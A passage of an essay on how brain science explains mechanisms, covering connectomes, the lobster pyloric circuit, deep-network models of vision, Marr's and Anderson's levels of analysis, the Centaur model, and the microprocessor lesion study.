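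Janne Lappalainen and his colleagues built a model of 64 types of cell in the fly's motion-sensing pathways and fixed its connections to match the connectome. Then they trained the 734 remaining parameters, such as how quickly each type of cell responds, until the model could detect movement in videos. They didn't train it on recordings of neural activity, yet its activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. To predict the circuit's activity from its wiring, they had to assume what the circuit was for, as Krakauer and colleagues would expect.

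Without such an assumption, wiring may leave much of a network's activity undetermined. In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar simulated pairs of networks with identical connections but different cell properties, and found that the two often behaved differently. When they adjusted one network to match recordings from a small subset of the other's neurons, the activity of the rest usually matched too. This suggests that researchers may not have to measure every cell's properties if they record the activity of some cells.

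The MICrONS project combined the two kinds of data in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Its results, published in April 2025, cover more than 200,000 cells, including about 84,000 neurons, and 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. Zhuokun Ding and his colleagues used these data to test the old idea that neurons with similar responses tend to connect. They found that connected pairs responded to more similar features than pairs whose branches passed close to each other without connecting. This rule holds both within and between areas of the cortex. But it describes a statistical pattern in the wiring and doesn't yet explain what the mouse sees or does.

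All these maps describe particular animals. When the FlyWire researchers compared their map with an earlier one of part of another fly's brain, they could not reliably find about a third of the cell types proposed in the earlier map.

### Twenty million versions of one small circuit

A small circuit in crustaceans shows how much individual animals might differ internally while behaving alike. The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that controls the stomach, produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire in a fixed order: the pacemaker cells, the LP cell, then the PY cells. The pacemaker cells inhibit the LP and PY cells, which fire on the rebound when the inhibition wears off.

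Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal must set the properties of this circuit. They reduced it to three model neurons connected by seven synapses, with five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with its own mixture of ion channels. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens, a conductance high enough to control the receiving cell almost completely. This gave 150 combinations of neurons and 135,000 combinations of synapses, and they simulated every pairing of the two.

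A circuit counted as normal if each of 15 features of its rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, was within two standard deviations of the average in recordings from 99 lobsters.

| Circuits | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Cells fire in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features within the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The circuits that passed included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, including zero. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the normal circuits. Prinz and colleagues then chose three normal circuits and looked for others that differed from each one by less than 10 per cent in all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, and most of the synapses still varied over the whole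 range.

These models are simplified, and the authors call them "semi-realistic". Real circuits must also keep working when hormones and other chemicals alter them, which might rule out many of the combinations. But a later study with a different model, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, also found wide variation, with seven of 15 parameters covering more than 94 per cent of their allowed range. Researchers have also found that the amounts of ion channels in the same identified cell differ severalfold between animals.

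Such variation can make averages misleading. Researchers often measure a property in many animals and report the mean, which treats the differences between animals as noise. Suppose that a rhythm requires two conductances whose product is about 100. One lobster has values of 2 and 50, and another has 50 and 2. Both conductances average 26, and the product of the averages is 676, so a lobster with the average values would not have the rhythm, although both real ones do. In 2002, Jorge Golowasch, Marder and their colleagues averaged the conductances of realistic model neurons that all behaved in the same way, and got a model neuron that behaved differently.

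The details still matter, since nearly 98 per cent of the combinations failed. The strengths work in combination, so an animal can make up for a change in one by changing others. A general explanation of the rhythm therefore has to describe what the working combinations have in common. For example, LP must recover from inhibition before PY does. In the normal model circuits, the pacemaker tends to inhibit LP through a strong fast synapse and a weak slow one, while its slow synapse onto PY tends to be strong. This pattern matches experiments on real animals, although the researchers had also chosen LP neurons that rebound sooner, which built in part of the difference in timing. This explanation describes cells and synapses, but coarsely enough to cover lobsters in which the strengths are very different.

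An explanation that leaves out differences between individual animals may stop being enough when conditions change. Marder's laboratory found that the rhythm in crabs keeps its pattern over a wide range of temperatures but breaks down above about 23°C, in different ways in different animals. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* makes the broader point that disturbances can reveal hidden differences between circuits that had seemed identical. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 models with different parameters and similar rhythms, and found that they tolerated changes in their synapses better than changes in their cells' ion channels. Researchers may need a crab's own parameter values to predict how it will respond to heat, but they don't need them to explain why crabs normally have the rhythm.

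### Deep networks as models of the visual system

If we cannot measure every quantity in a brain, we might train an artificial network to do the same task and see whether it develops similar activity. In the early 2010s, neuroscientists began trying this with the ventral visual pathway, a series of brain areas that helps primates recognise objects. They used convolutional networks, in which each unit receives input from a small patch of the image or of the previous layer, and the same weights apply at every position.

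Researchers first train a neural network to sort photographs into categories, often a thousand of them. They then show the same images to the network and to a monkey, and look for a weighted sum of the units in one layer that reproduces a neuron's responses. They test the weights on new images. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, report that the upper layers predict about half the variance in the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, near the end of the visual pathway. Middle layers best match an intermediate area, V4, and early layers match the first visual areas. The networks predicted responses in the inferior temporal cortex better than a model given the correct category of every object, so the labels alone don't explain their success.

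The networks can also guide interventions. In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used one to design images that would drive chosen neurons in V4. Many of these neurons fired faster for the designed images than for any natural photograph in the experiment.

But a good fit does not show that the brain and the network work in the same way. In 2024, Colin Conwell and colleagues compared more than 200 networks with recordings of human brain activity and found that some with very different designs predicted the activity about equally well. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues discuss another test in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, in which Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love fed brain activity into a network to see where it would help the network categorise images. Even activity from early visual areas worked best in a late layer, which is hard to reconcile with a simple match between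 layers and areas. Some networks also rely heavily on texture and may classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, whereas people usually see a cat.

Colaço and colleagues think the question "Do these networks explain vision?" is too vague to answer. A network may help explain the order of processing stages without explaining how the brain learns, and the texture errors count against it only if we wanted to explain how people categorise objects. This is sensible, but researchers still have to decide which features of each network they think the brain shares.

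A common complaint is that such models replace one black box with another. Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a network trained to recognise sounds, which may predict activity in the auditory brain better than any hand-designed model. But a hand-designed model expresses a hypothesis, for instance that the brain analyses pitch and timing separately, whereas researchers don't know in advance what hypothesis the trained network expresses. Thompson replies that whether something is a black box depends on what we want to know. We can read every number in a network, and it may become more intelligible as methods for studying it improve. This is a reason to expect progress, but a critic can fairly answer that the network won't explain much to anyone until that progress is made.

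### When does a model match the brain at the right level?

Cao and Yamins propose criteria for deciding whether a network describes the brain's mechanism. They start from Kaplan and Craver's requirement that a model's variables correspond to real parts and activities, and add two more.

The model must be runnable, meaning that it can take the kind of input the animal receives, such as a new image, and produce the behaviour we want to explain. This requirement prevents us from leaving out too much. For example, a diagram with one box for each visual area may be accurate, but it lacks the detail needed to recognise a cat in an image.

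We must also be able to match the model to a brain in the same way that we match one brain to another. No neuron in one monkey's inferior temporal cortex has an exact counterpart in another's, but a weighted sum of neurons in monkey S may reproduce the response of neuron i in monkey T to any image x:

response of i in T to x = a₁ × (response of neuron 1 in S to x) + a₂ × (response of neuron 2 in S to x) + …

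The weights a₁, a₂ and so on stay the same for every image. If we use weighted sums to match neurons between monkeys, we should also use them to match a network's units to a monkey's neurons. In the retina, where animals are more alike, we might require a separate counterpart for each cell.

Together, these requirements narrow down the level. A network with one enormous layer could in principle perform the same task as a deep one, but we could not match it to the brain area by area. The model can leave out ion channels, because we are matching it to the brain by firing rates, not chemistry. Researchers trained a seven-layer network to imitate the electrical behaviour of a single neuron, and its predictions were accurate. Cao and Yamins still reject it as a mechanism, because its layers and units do not correspond to anything in the cell.

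The second requirement also sets a reasonable standard of accuracy. If one monkey's neurons cannot perfectly predict another's, we should not expect a network to do so. Cao and Yamins estimate that, after allowing for this variation between monkeys, networks explain about 87 per cent of the variance in the inferior temporal cortex. This figure relies on an unpublished measurement. It also looks too high, because they give correlations of about 0.7 between network and monkey and 0.8 between monkeys, and dividing the first by the second and squaring the result gives about 77 per cent.

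Variation like that in the pyloric circuit is a good reason to compare models with a population of animals rather than one ideal brain. But when Cao and Yamins wrote, nobody had recorded enough neurons to establish which kind of matching works between monkeys, and they accept that weighted sums may be too permissive. For example, such sums can change the proportion of cells that respond to faces, even though that proportion is similar across monkeys. Their criteria also start from a chosen capacity, in this case recognising an object at a glance. A network that meets the criteria for that capacity may fail them for another, such as judging shape when the texture is misleading.

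The criteria don't require anyone to understand the network, and Cao and Yamins treat intelligibility as a separate problem. They doubt that vision has a short, easily interpreted procedure like the one Jeffress found for the owl. They expect to learn more by asking how the demands of the task shaped the system through evolution or training.

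## Why does cognitive science often stop above the neurons?

Cognitive scientists study perception, memory and reasoning, and many of their theories don't mention neurons. They once had no choice, because they could time people's answers and count their mistakes but could not record from the cells involved. Marr gave another reason, which still applies now that recordings are plentiful. He thought we could not understand what neurons do until we knew what problem they were solving.

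### Why Marr started with the task

In the 1950s and 1960s, physiologists found cells that responded to surprisingly specific things. Some cells in a frog's retina seemed suited to detecting flies, and Charles Gross later found cells in monkeys that responded best to the shape of a hand. Marr came to think that such findings described the cells without explaining them. Even if someone found a cell that fired only at the sight of your grandmother, he argued, we would not know why the brain had it or how it arose from the responses of other cells. He compared studying perception by looking only at neurons to studying how birds fly by looking only at feathers.

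His work with Tomaso Poggio on depth shows what he wanted instead. Our eyes see the world from slightly different positions, so a nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. The brain can work out depth from the shift if it knows which point in one image matches which point in the other. People can do this even with patterns of random dots, which contain nothing to recognise. But with four identical dots in a row in each image, there are 16 possible pairs, and only four of them are right. Marr and Poggio found the missing information in facts about the physical world:

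- Two dots can match only if the same mark on a surface could have produced both.
- A mark is in only one place at a time, so each dot should have only one match.
- Most surfaces are smooth, so depth changes gradually almost everywhere.

In 1976 Marr and Poggio turned these facts into a procedure with one unit for each possible match. Units that stand for rival matches of the same dot inhibit one another, and units for neighbouring matches at the same depth excite one another. After several rounds, mostly the correct matches remain active. A physiologist who recorded from such a network would find that one unit suppresses another, but would need the fact about marks to explain why. In 1979 they proposed a different procedure, which relies on the same facts but matches blurred images before sharp ones. The analysis of the task therefore applies to both algorithms, but it could not show which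 algorithm the brain uses.

### Should learning and evolution be levels too?

Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, argues that we also need to understand how a child learns to see and how evolution produced the ability to learn, both of which he and Marr had left out. He places learning above the task in his list of levels, and evolution above learning. One of his reasons is that engineers who know how to train a machine to recognise objects can reproduce that ability without knowing what procedure the machine uses.

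Learning may also explain features of the brain that the task alone does not. Poggio estimates that a single object can produce about 100 million distinguishable images as it moves, turns and changes distance. A system that had to learn every view of a face separately might need that many examples, but a system that had already learned to discount changes of view might need only one example. He suggests that the visual pathway has a series of stages because they help it learn to discount these changes.

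Poggio printed two colleagues' objections to his list. Keith Nishihara pointed out that learning has its own task, algorithm and hardware, so we could analyse it with Marr's original three levels. Joel Leibo doubted that anyone could completely describe a system at the "learning" level. These are good objections. A learning rule explains how a system came to use its present procedure (an etiological explanation, in Siegel and Craver's sense) but doesn't describe that procedure. Poggio accepts that other lists may be more logical and says he wanted to capture what scientists now count as understanding.

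### Predicting behaviour from goals and surroundings

Other cognitive scientists proposed their own levels, which Varma (2014) discusses alongside Marr's in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*. In 1982 Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence research, called his top level the knowledge level. At this level, we describe an agent only by its goals, knowledge and available actions, and assume that it will choose an action it knows will achieve a goal. If a woman wants to catch a train and knows that only a taxi will get her there in time, we can predict that she will take a taxi without knowing whether she pictured the timetable or recited it.

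Newell recognised that such predictions are incomplete. If a friend's car would also get her there in time, we can't tell whether she will take it. The assumption also implies that people draw every conclusion that follows from what they know, so anyone who knew the rules of chess would always find the best move.

In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson proposed a method called rational analysis, which relies more on facts about the environment than on assumptions about the mind. Researchers specify a person's goal, describe the environment, assume as little as possible about the limits on people's thinking, and work out what behaviour would be best. Then they check whether people behave that way.

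Anderson applied this to forgetting. Let p be the chance that we need a particular memory now, G the value of finding it if we do, and C the cost of considering it. The memory is worth considering only if

pG > C, or equivalently p > C/G.

To predict forgetting, we therefore need to know how p changes with time. In 1991 Anderson and Lael Schooler estimated this from words in *New York Times* headlines, words that people said to young children, and the senders of Anderson's email. In all three records, the odds that an item would appear again fell roughly as a power of the time since it last appeared.

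Suppose that p is inversely proportional to the square root of the time since we last used a memory, and is 10 per cent after one day. It will be 5 per cent after four days, 2 per cent after 25 and 1 per cent after 100. If C is a fiftieth of G, the memory stops being worth considering after 25 days. If the brain's estimates of p vary at random, recall should fade quickly at first and then more slowly, rather than stop suddenly at 25 days. This is roughly how people forget, and we have derived it without assuming anything about how the brain stores memories.

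### Could any behaviour be the best one for some task?

Critics object that we can make almost any behaviour look rational by choosing the task to fit. If a man carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30 per cent, we can say he minds getting wet more than 3.3 times as much as carrying it, and if he leaves it at home, we can say he minds getting wet less than that. Matt Jones and Bradley Love in 2011, and Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis in 2012, raised objections of this kind to theories that treat thought as optimal statistical inference. Anderson and Schooler partly avoided the problem by measuring the environment separately from people's memories, but they had to choose which records to count and had no independent measure of C/G.

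Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths replied in 2020 with an approach they call resource-rational analysis. They look for the procedure that gives the best results once the time and computation it uses are counted against it. This rules out procedures that need more time or computation than a brain has, and it can explain behaviour that otherwise looks irrational.

Suppose people bet repeatedly on which of two lights will come on, and the left one comes on 70 per cent of the time. They would win 70 per cent of their bets by always choosing left. But people often choose left only about 70 per cent of the time, which wins 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent. They would do this if they recalled one past result at random and bet on the same light. If they recalled three results and followed the majority, they would win about 61 per cent. Recalling one result therefore adds eight points to the win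 rate from random guessing, and recalling two more adds only about three. Edward Vul and his colleagues argued in 2014 that when recalling examples takes time, stopping after very few can be the best policy.

The effort of recall is another number that a theorist could choose to fit the behaviour, so adding it doesn't by itself answer the critics. Researchers also have to measure that effort, or predict how behaviour will change when the effort or the reward changes. In this example, higher stakes should make people think longer and choose left more often. In 2002 David Shanks and his colleagues found that many people learned to choose the likelier option almost every time when they had large payments, regular feedback and long training, and that the payments contributed to this.

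### Pictures or statements in the head?

Anderson had already given cognitive scientists a reason to be cautious about mechanisms. In the 1970s they disagreed about whether people imagine things with picture-like representations or with propositions (abstract statements such as "this line is longer than that one"). Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour alone could not settle the question.

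One of his examples is an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, who showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or a mirror image. People generally took longer the further a letter was from upright, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. In a picture theory, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, rotates the grid in small steps until it is upright, and compares it with a stored letter. But the mind might store a list of statements about the letter's lines, including one that gives the angle of its axis, and change that angle in small steps. This would produce the same answers in the same times. Anderson argues that changing a number in small steps is no more arbitrary than rotating a picture that way.

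His general proof uses three operations. E turns a stimulus S into an internal state, T turns one state into the next, and D turns the last state into a response. Let f translate each state into a state of a rival theory without ever giving two states the same translation, and let f⁻¹ translate back. The rival theory then uses these operations, applied from right to left:

E* = f E, T* = f T f⁻¹, D* = D f⁻¹.

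When we run the rival theory, each translation cancels the next one:

D* T* E*(S) = D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E(S) = D T E(S).

The two theories therefore predict the same response to each stimulus. They also predict the same reaction times if each step takes equally long in both. This might require the rival theory to translate back and forth very fast, but there is sometimes a shortcut, such as changing one angle instead of redrawing a grid.

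The proof doesn't cover every pair of theories. Suppose that in one theory people store the exact position of each dot, and in another they store only the number of dots. No f⁻¹ can recover the positions from the number, and we can test the theories by asking people where the dots were. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, rejected the assumption that such a translation connects rival theories, and argued that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. Anderson still thought it was worthwhile to build and test models. An experiment that refutes a model also refutes all its equivalents, even if no experiment can distinguish them.

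### How to narrow down the procedure

Zenon Pylyshyn wanted more from a model than the right answers. He wanted strong equivalence, which Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, explains with a computer that gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. It might be calculating

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n,

or it might add 2n − n at the end instead of n. These procedures are weakly equivalent, because they always give the same output. To be strongly equivalent, they would also have to go through corresponding intermediate states in the same order, and the doubling is an extra step.

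By this definition, Anderson's two theories of letter rotation are strongly equivalent, since f pairs up all their states. Anderson sympathised with people who felt the distinction between such theories was almost meaningless. But Pylyshyn also required a model's basic steps to be operations the mind can perform directly. So we would still have to ask whether the mind can rotate a grid or change an angle in one step.

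Reaction times can rule out some procedures. In 1966 Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits and then asked whether a test digit had been on it. Each extra digit added about 38 milliseconds to their reaction times. If people checked the digits one by one and stopped when they found a match, they would check 3.5 digits on average when the test digit was on a list of six, but all six when it was not. Extra digits would then add about half as much time to "yes" answers as to "no" answers. Sternberg found that they added about the same, which suggests that people check the whole list. Buller takes this as evidence that we cannot assume the brain uses the most efficient procedure, though finishing the list might be quicker than stopping after each digit to decide whether to answer.

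James Townsend later showed that a system that compares all the digits at once could also produce these times, if each comparison slows down as the number of digits grows. Buller also argues that reaction times can support one procedure over another only if each kind of step corresponds to a kind of brain state. If the brain performed similar comparisons in a completely different way on each occasion, we would have no reason to expect them to take similar times. If he is right, cognitive scientists who use reaction times to choose between procedures are assuming this correspondence, even when their theories leave out neurons.

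Errors can be more revealing. A child who answers 52 − 37 = 25 may be subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. If so, she should also answer 81 − 26 = 65, which a careless child would be unlikely to do. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton used patterns like this to diagnose individual children's faulty procedures.

Pylyshyn proposed another test. A basic operation should not depend on what a person believes or wants. People who imagine moving across a map take longer to reach distant places. But when Pylyshyn asked people for the compass direction from one place to another on an imagined map, distance did not affect how long they took. He concluded that people take longer in the original task because they are imitating what they know about real journeys, not because of how the mind stores the map.

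Neural recordings can show some of the intermediate states directly. In 1989 Apostolos Georgopoulos and his colleagues trained a monkey to move a handle at 90 degrees to the direction of a light. Before the movement, the direction represented by the combined activity of cells in its motor cortex turned gradually from that of the light towards that of the movement. This is good evidence that the rotation happens in small steps, but both of Anderson's theories predict them. In 1999 Stephen Kosslyn and his colleagues disrupted early visual cortex, where cells form a map of the visual field, and people became slower to answer questions about patterns they were imagining. This favours the picture theory, but a patient who had lost nearly all of the primary visual cortex still reported vivid images. As Anderson expected, decisive physiological evidence has been hard to get, though he thought it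 possible in principle.

### Does Centaur explain human choices?

Anderson complained in 1978 that no model came close to accounting for all the data on imagery. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in July 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues attempted something much broader with Centaur, a model that predicts what people will choose in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. Centaur is based on Llama 3.1, a language model, which is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. They wrote out 160 psychological experiments as text, including 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, and fine-tuned Llama (trained it further) to predict the choices. They left the original weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number.

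They held back a tenth of the participants for testing, and also tested the model on experiments that were not in the training data. Each score in the table is the average of −log(probability the model gave to the person's actual choice), so lower scores are better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
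| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the cognitive models. It outperformed them in all but one of the familiar experiments. Its uncertainty about a choice also predicted how long people took to make it, and its activations predicted the brain activity of 94 people better than Llama's did.

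*Not Even Wrong* (2025) denies that this makes Centaur a model of cognition. It calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", because Centaur offers no mechanisms of thought. It adds that the same method could model any behaviour, including behaviour that doesn't come from humans. Binz and colleagues did find that Centaur predicted human responses in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35 per cent. This shows that Centaur had learned something specific to people, but not that it works as people do, since training it in the same way on the agent's choices instead might well have reversed the result.

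Other tests have found specific failures. Bowers and his colleagues reported that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people usually recall about seven. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the task description and left only the record of a person's choices, Centaur still did better than the cognitive models on some tasks. It may therefore be relying partly on patterns in the choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that any assessment of a fine-tuned model has to examine its training data carefully. Such a check matters for the task with a new story, which replaced spaceships with magic carpets but otherwise resembled an experiment in the training data.

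Binz and colleagues make a more modest claim than their critics suggest. They call a predictive model of behaviour a first step, and say the next is to turn Centaur into a theory. They show how Centaur can help with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model generated a rule to explain the choices: people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, counting positive ratings and following the most reliable expert. This improved the score from 181.7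 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5, on a measure that rewards accuracy and penalises complexity (lower is better).

The explanation is the weighted average, which is short enough to understand and test. Centaur helped by showing which of the remaining errors were avoidable. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) also applies Centaur to how people understand computer code. Binz and colleagues hope to find hypotheses about human thought by studying Centaur's internal workings. If they find a procedure there, they will still need evidence from human studies that people use it too, because a different procedure could make the same predictions.

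## How can a field tell whether it has understood a mechanism?

Researchers who find a procedure inside a brain or a model often feel that they now understand how it works. This feeling helps them decide when to stop looking, but people also feel they understand many things they cannot explain.

### Why the feeling of understanding is a poor test

Most people would say they know how a zip works, but to explain it you have to say that two channels in the slider bring the rows of teeth together at an angle, so that the bump on each tooth fits into a hollow in the tooth opposite. When you pull the other way, a wedge between the channels pushes the rows apart, and you have to say that too.

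In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge their knowledge of such mechanisms. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, including zips and can openers.
3. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items.
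4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism.
5. They read an expert's explanation.

Participants rated their original knowledge again after each of the last three steps. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) reports that the ratings dropped sharply and that people were often shocked by how little they knew. This overestimation of one's own understanding is called the illusion of explanatory depth. People judge their knowledge of facts, film plots and procedures much more accurately. The illusion may arise partly because people confuse levels. Someone who knows that brakes slow a car may feel that she also knows how the brake lines and pads do it.

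The drop in ratings may have other causes. People may misread the first question, an objection that *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) discusses. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining a zip also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood how snow forms, so trying to explain one thing may make people more modest about their understanding in general. In either case, a high first rating did not mean that someone could explain the mechanism.

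Ylikoski hypothesizes that scientists have the same illusion. They can't check their explanations against an expert's, because nobody has the answer yet, and journals give them detailed rules for reporting data and methods but almost none for explanations. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, argues that science succeeds because scientists learn to make use of what others understand. This makes a whole field's understanding harder to judge, since no scientist can tell by introspection how much her colleagues know.

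### The appeal of lower-level detail

People who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation is that they have trouble imagining another person's point of view. A bad one is that they make more mistakes when judging other people's knowledge, which only restates the finding. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, showed people explanations like these, with or without an irrelevant remark about the brain, such as a statement that scans implicate frontal lobe circuits. The remark made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and neuroscience students, but not to experts.

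In the original experiment, the explanations that mentioned the brain were also longer, so *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) repeated it with matched lengths. On a scale from −3 to +3, explanations with neuroscience had an average rating of 0.34 and those without it 0.11, a difference of only about 0.13 standard deviations. People rated good explanations 0.71 points higher than circular ones, about three times the difference that neuroscience made. When they had to choose between a good explanation and a circular one, they generally chose the good one unless only the circular one mentioned the brain.

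Later work supports the effect. Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*, combined 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants. They describe the effect as typically small or moderate, and say it doesn't change how much people understand. Pictures of brains seem to add little. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to replicate an earlier finding that such pictures are persuasive. In ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, they found that the pictures had almost no influence.

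The effect also depends on the audience and the example. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports an online study of 430 people in which irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. But when 887 biology and biochemistry students rated the example about other people's knowledge, the remark about the brain lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to +2.

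In 2016 Emily Hopkins and her colleagues found that, in several sciences besides neuroscience, people preferred explanations that mentioned smaller parts or more fundamental processes, even when these were irrelevant. Researchers may therefore feel that they have made progress whenever someone describes a lower level, even if the description explains nothing.

### Lazebnik's radio

In 2002, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined how his colleagues would repair a broken transistor radio. They would buy many identical working radios, open them, and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios, and record which damage caused which fault. Eventually they would have a list of every part, what it connects to, and what happens without it.

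This list would help if a part had burnt out, because they could replace it. But a radio can also fail when its parts are intact but out of tune. In a simple radio, a coil and a capacitor select the station, at the frequency

f = 1/(2π√(LC)),

where L is the inductance of the coil and C the capacitance of the capacitor. A coil of 200 microhenries and a capacitor of 127 picofarads select a station at about 1,000 kilohertz. If the capacitance drifts up by 10 per cent, the radio selects 950 kilohertz instead, and the station disappears. Both parts look normal. Removing either would silence a working radio, so that experiment wouldn't reveal the fault either. But anyone who knows the equation can fix the radio by adjusting the coil or the capacitor, since only the product of L and C matters.

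Lazebnik wanted biologists to adopt a standard, quantitative language like the engineer's circuit diagram. The biologists he describes are caricatures, and some real ones already worked this way. Hodgkin and Huxley had described the nerve impulse as an electrical circuit fifty years earlier.

### A microprocessor as an experimental animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried a similar experiment on a real device, the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. An earlier team had exposed and photographed the chip's circuits, worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) connect, and built a simulation accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of an animal, and simulated ten seconds of each with nobody playing.

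Engineers already know how the chip works. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The addition circuit is made of one-digit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording asked how much of this design the standard methods of neuroscience would recover.

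**Connectivity.** They used an algorithm to sort the transistors into types by their connections, as neuroscientists sort cells. Some types matched real roles, such as storing a digit or inverting a signal. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting did not reveal how the chip processes information.

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017), Jonas and Kording simulated lesions to a chip that ran three video games. They disabled each transistor in turn by fixing it in the "on" position, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were each needed for two games, and 186 for only one. The other 45 per cent made no difference. A neuroscientist might conclude that the transistors needed only for *Donkey Kong* are specialised for that game,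 but they perform simple operations that any program can use.

Neuroscientists often plot tuning curves, which show how a cell's firing rate varies with some property of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, and compared its spike rate with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, although none of the examples they show has any direct role in setting it.

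They averaged the activity in five regions and found rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these rhythms were only by-products of the computation. They also tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another. This method correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

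**Dimension reduction.** Finally, Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all the transistors with six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory, both of which are real parts of the design. But they had chosen six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they recognised the signals only because they already had a list of them.

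So the methods revealed several facts about the chip, but not its cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions, or how it adds. Even a complete account of the chip would not explain why the hero of *Donkey Kong* jumps when he does, because the same chip runs all three games and the program in the game's cartridge determines when he jumps.

### Does it matter that chips are unlike brains?

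Jonas and Kording accept that the brain and the 6502 chip differ greatly. Neurons are slower and noisier than transistors, they have many more inputs, and far more of them work at once. Evolution produced the brain, whereas a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. But many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It has only a few thousand parts, all of one type, and it behaves identically every time. Researchers can also record from every part and change any of them. Jonas and Kording therefore question whether methods that fail on the chip would work on a brain.

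This answer is only partly convincing, because a simpler system can still be a poor match for a particular method. The 6502 is a general-purpose machine that uses the same adder in every game, so we should not expect a separate part for each game. Jonas and Kording concede that a large mammalian brain has far more specialised parts. Neuroscientists can also design tasks to isolate a single ability, and the lesions would have been easier to interpret if the chip had only done addition. Jonas and Kording reply that tasks which engage only one process in a brain are extremely hard to find.

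The experiment shows that these methods can produce misleading results that look like discoveries. It also supports starting with a theory. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. Similarly, physiologists could recognise the owl's circuit because Jeffress had already proposed it.

### Understanding a model and understanding a phenomenon

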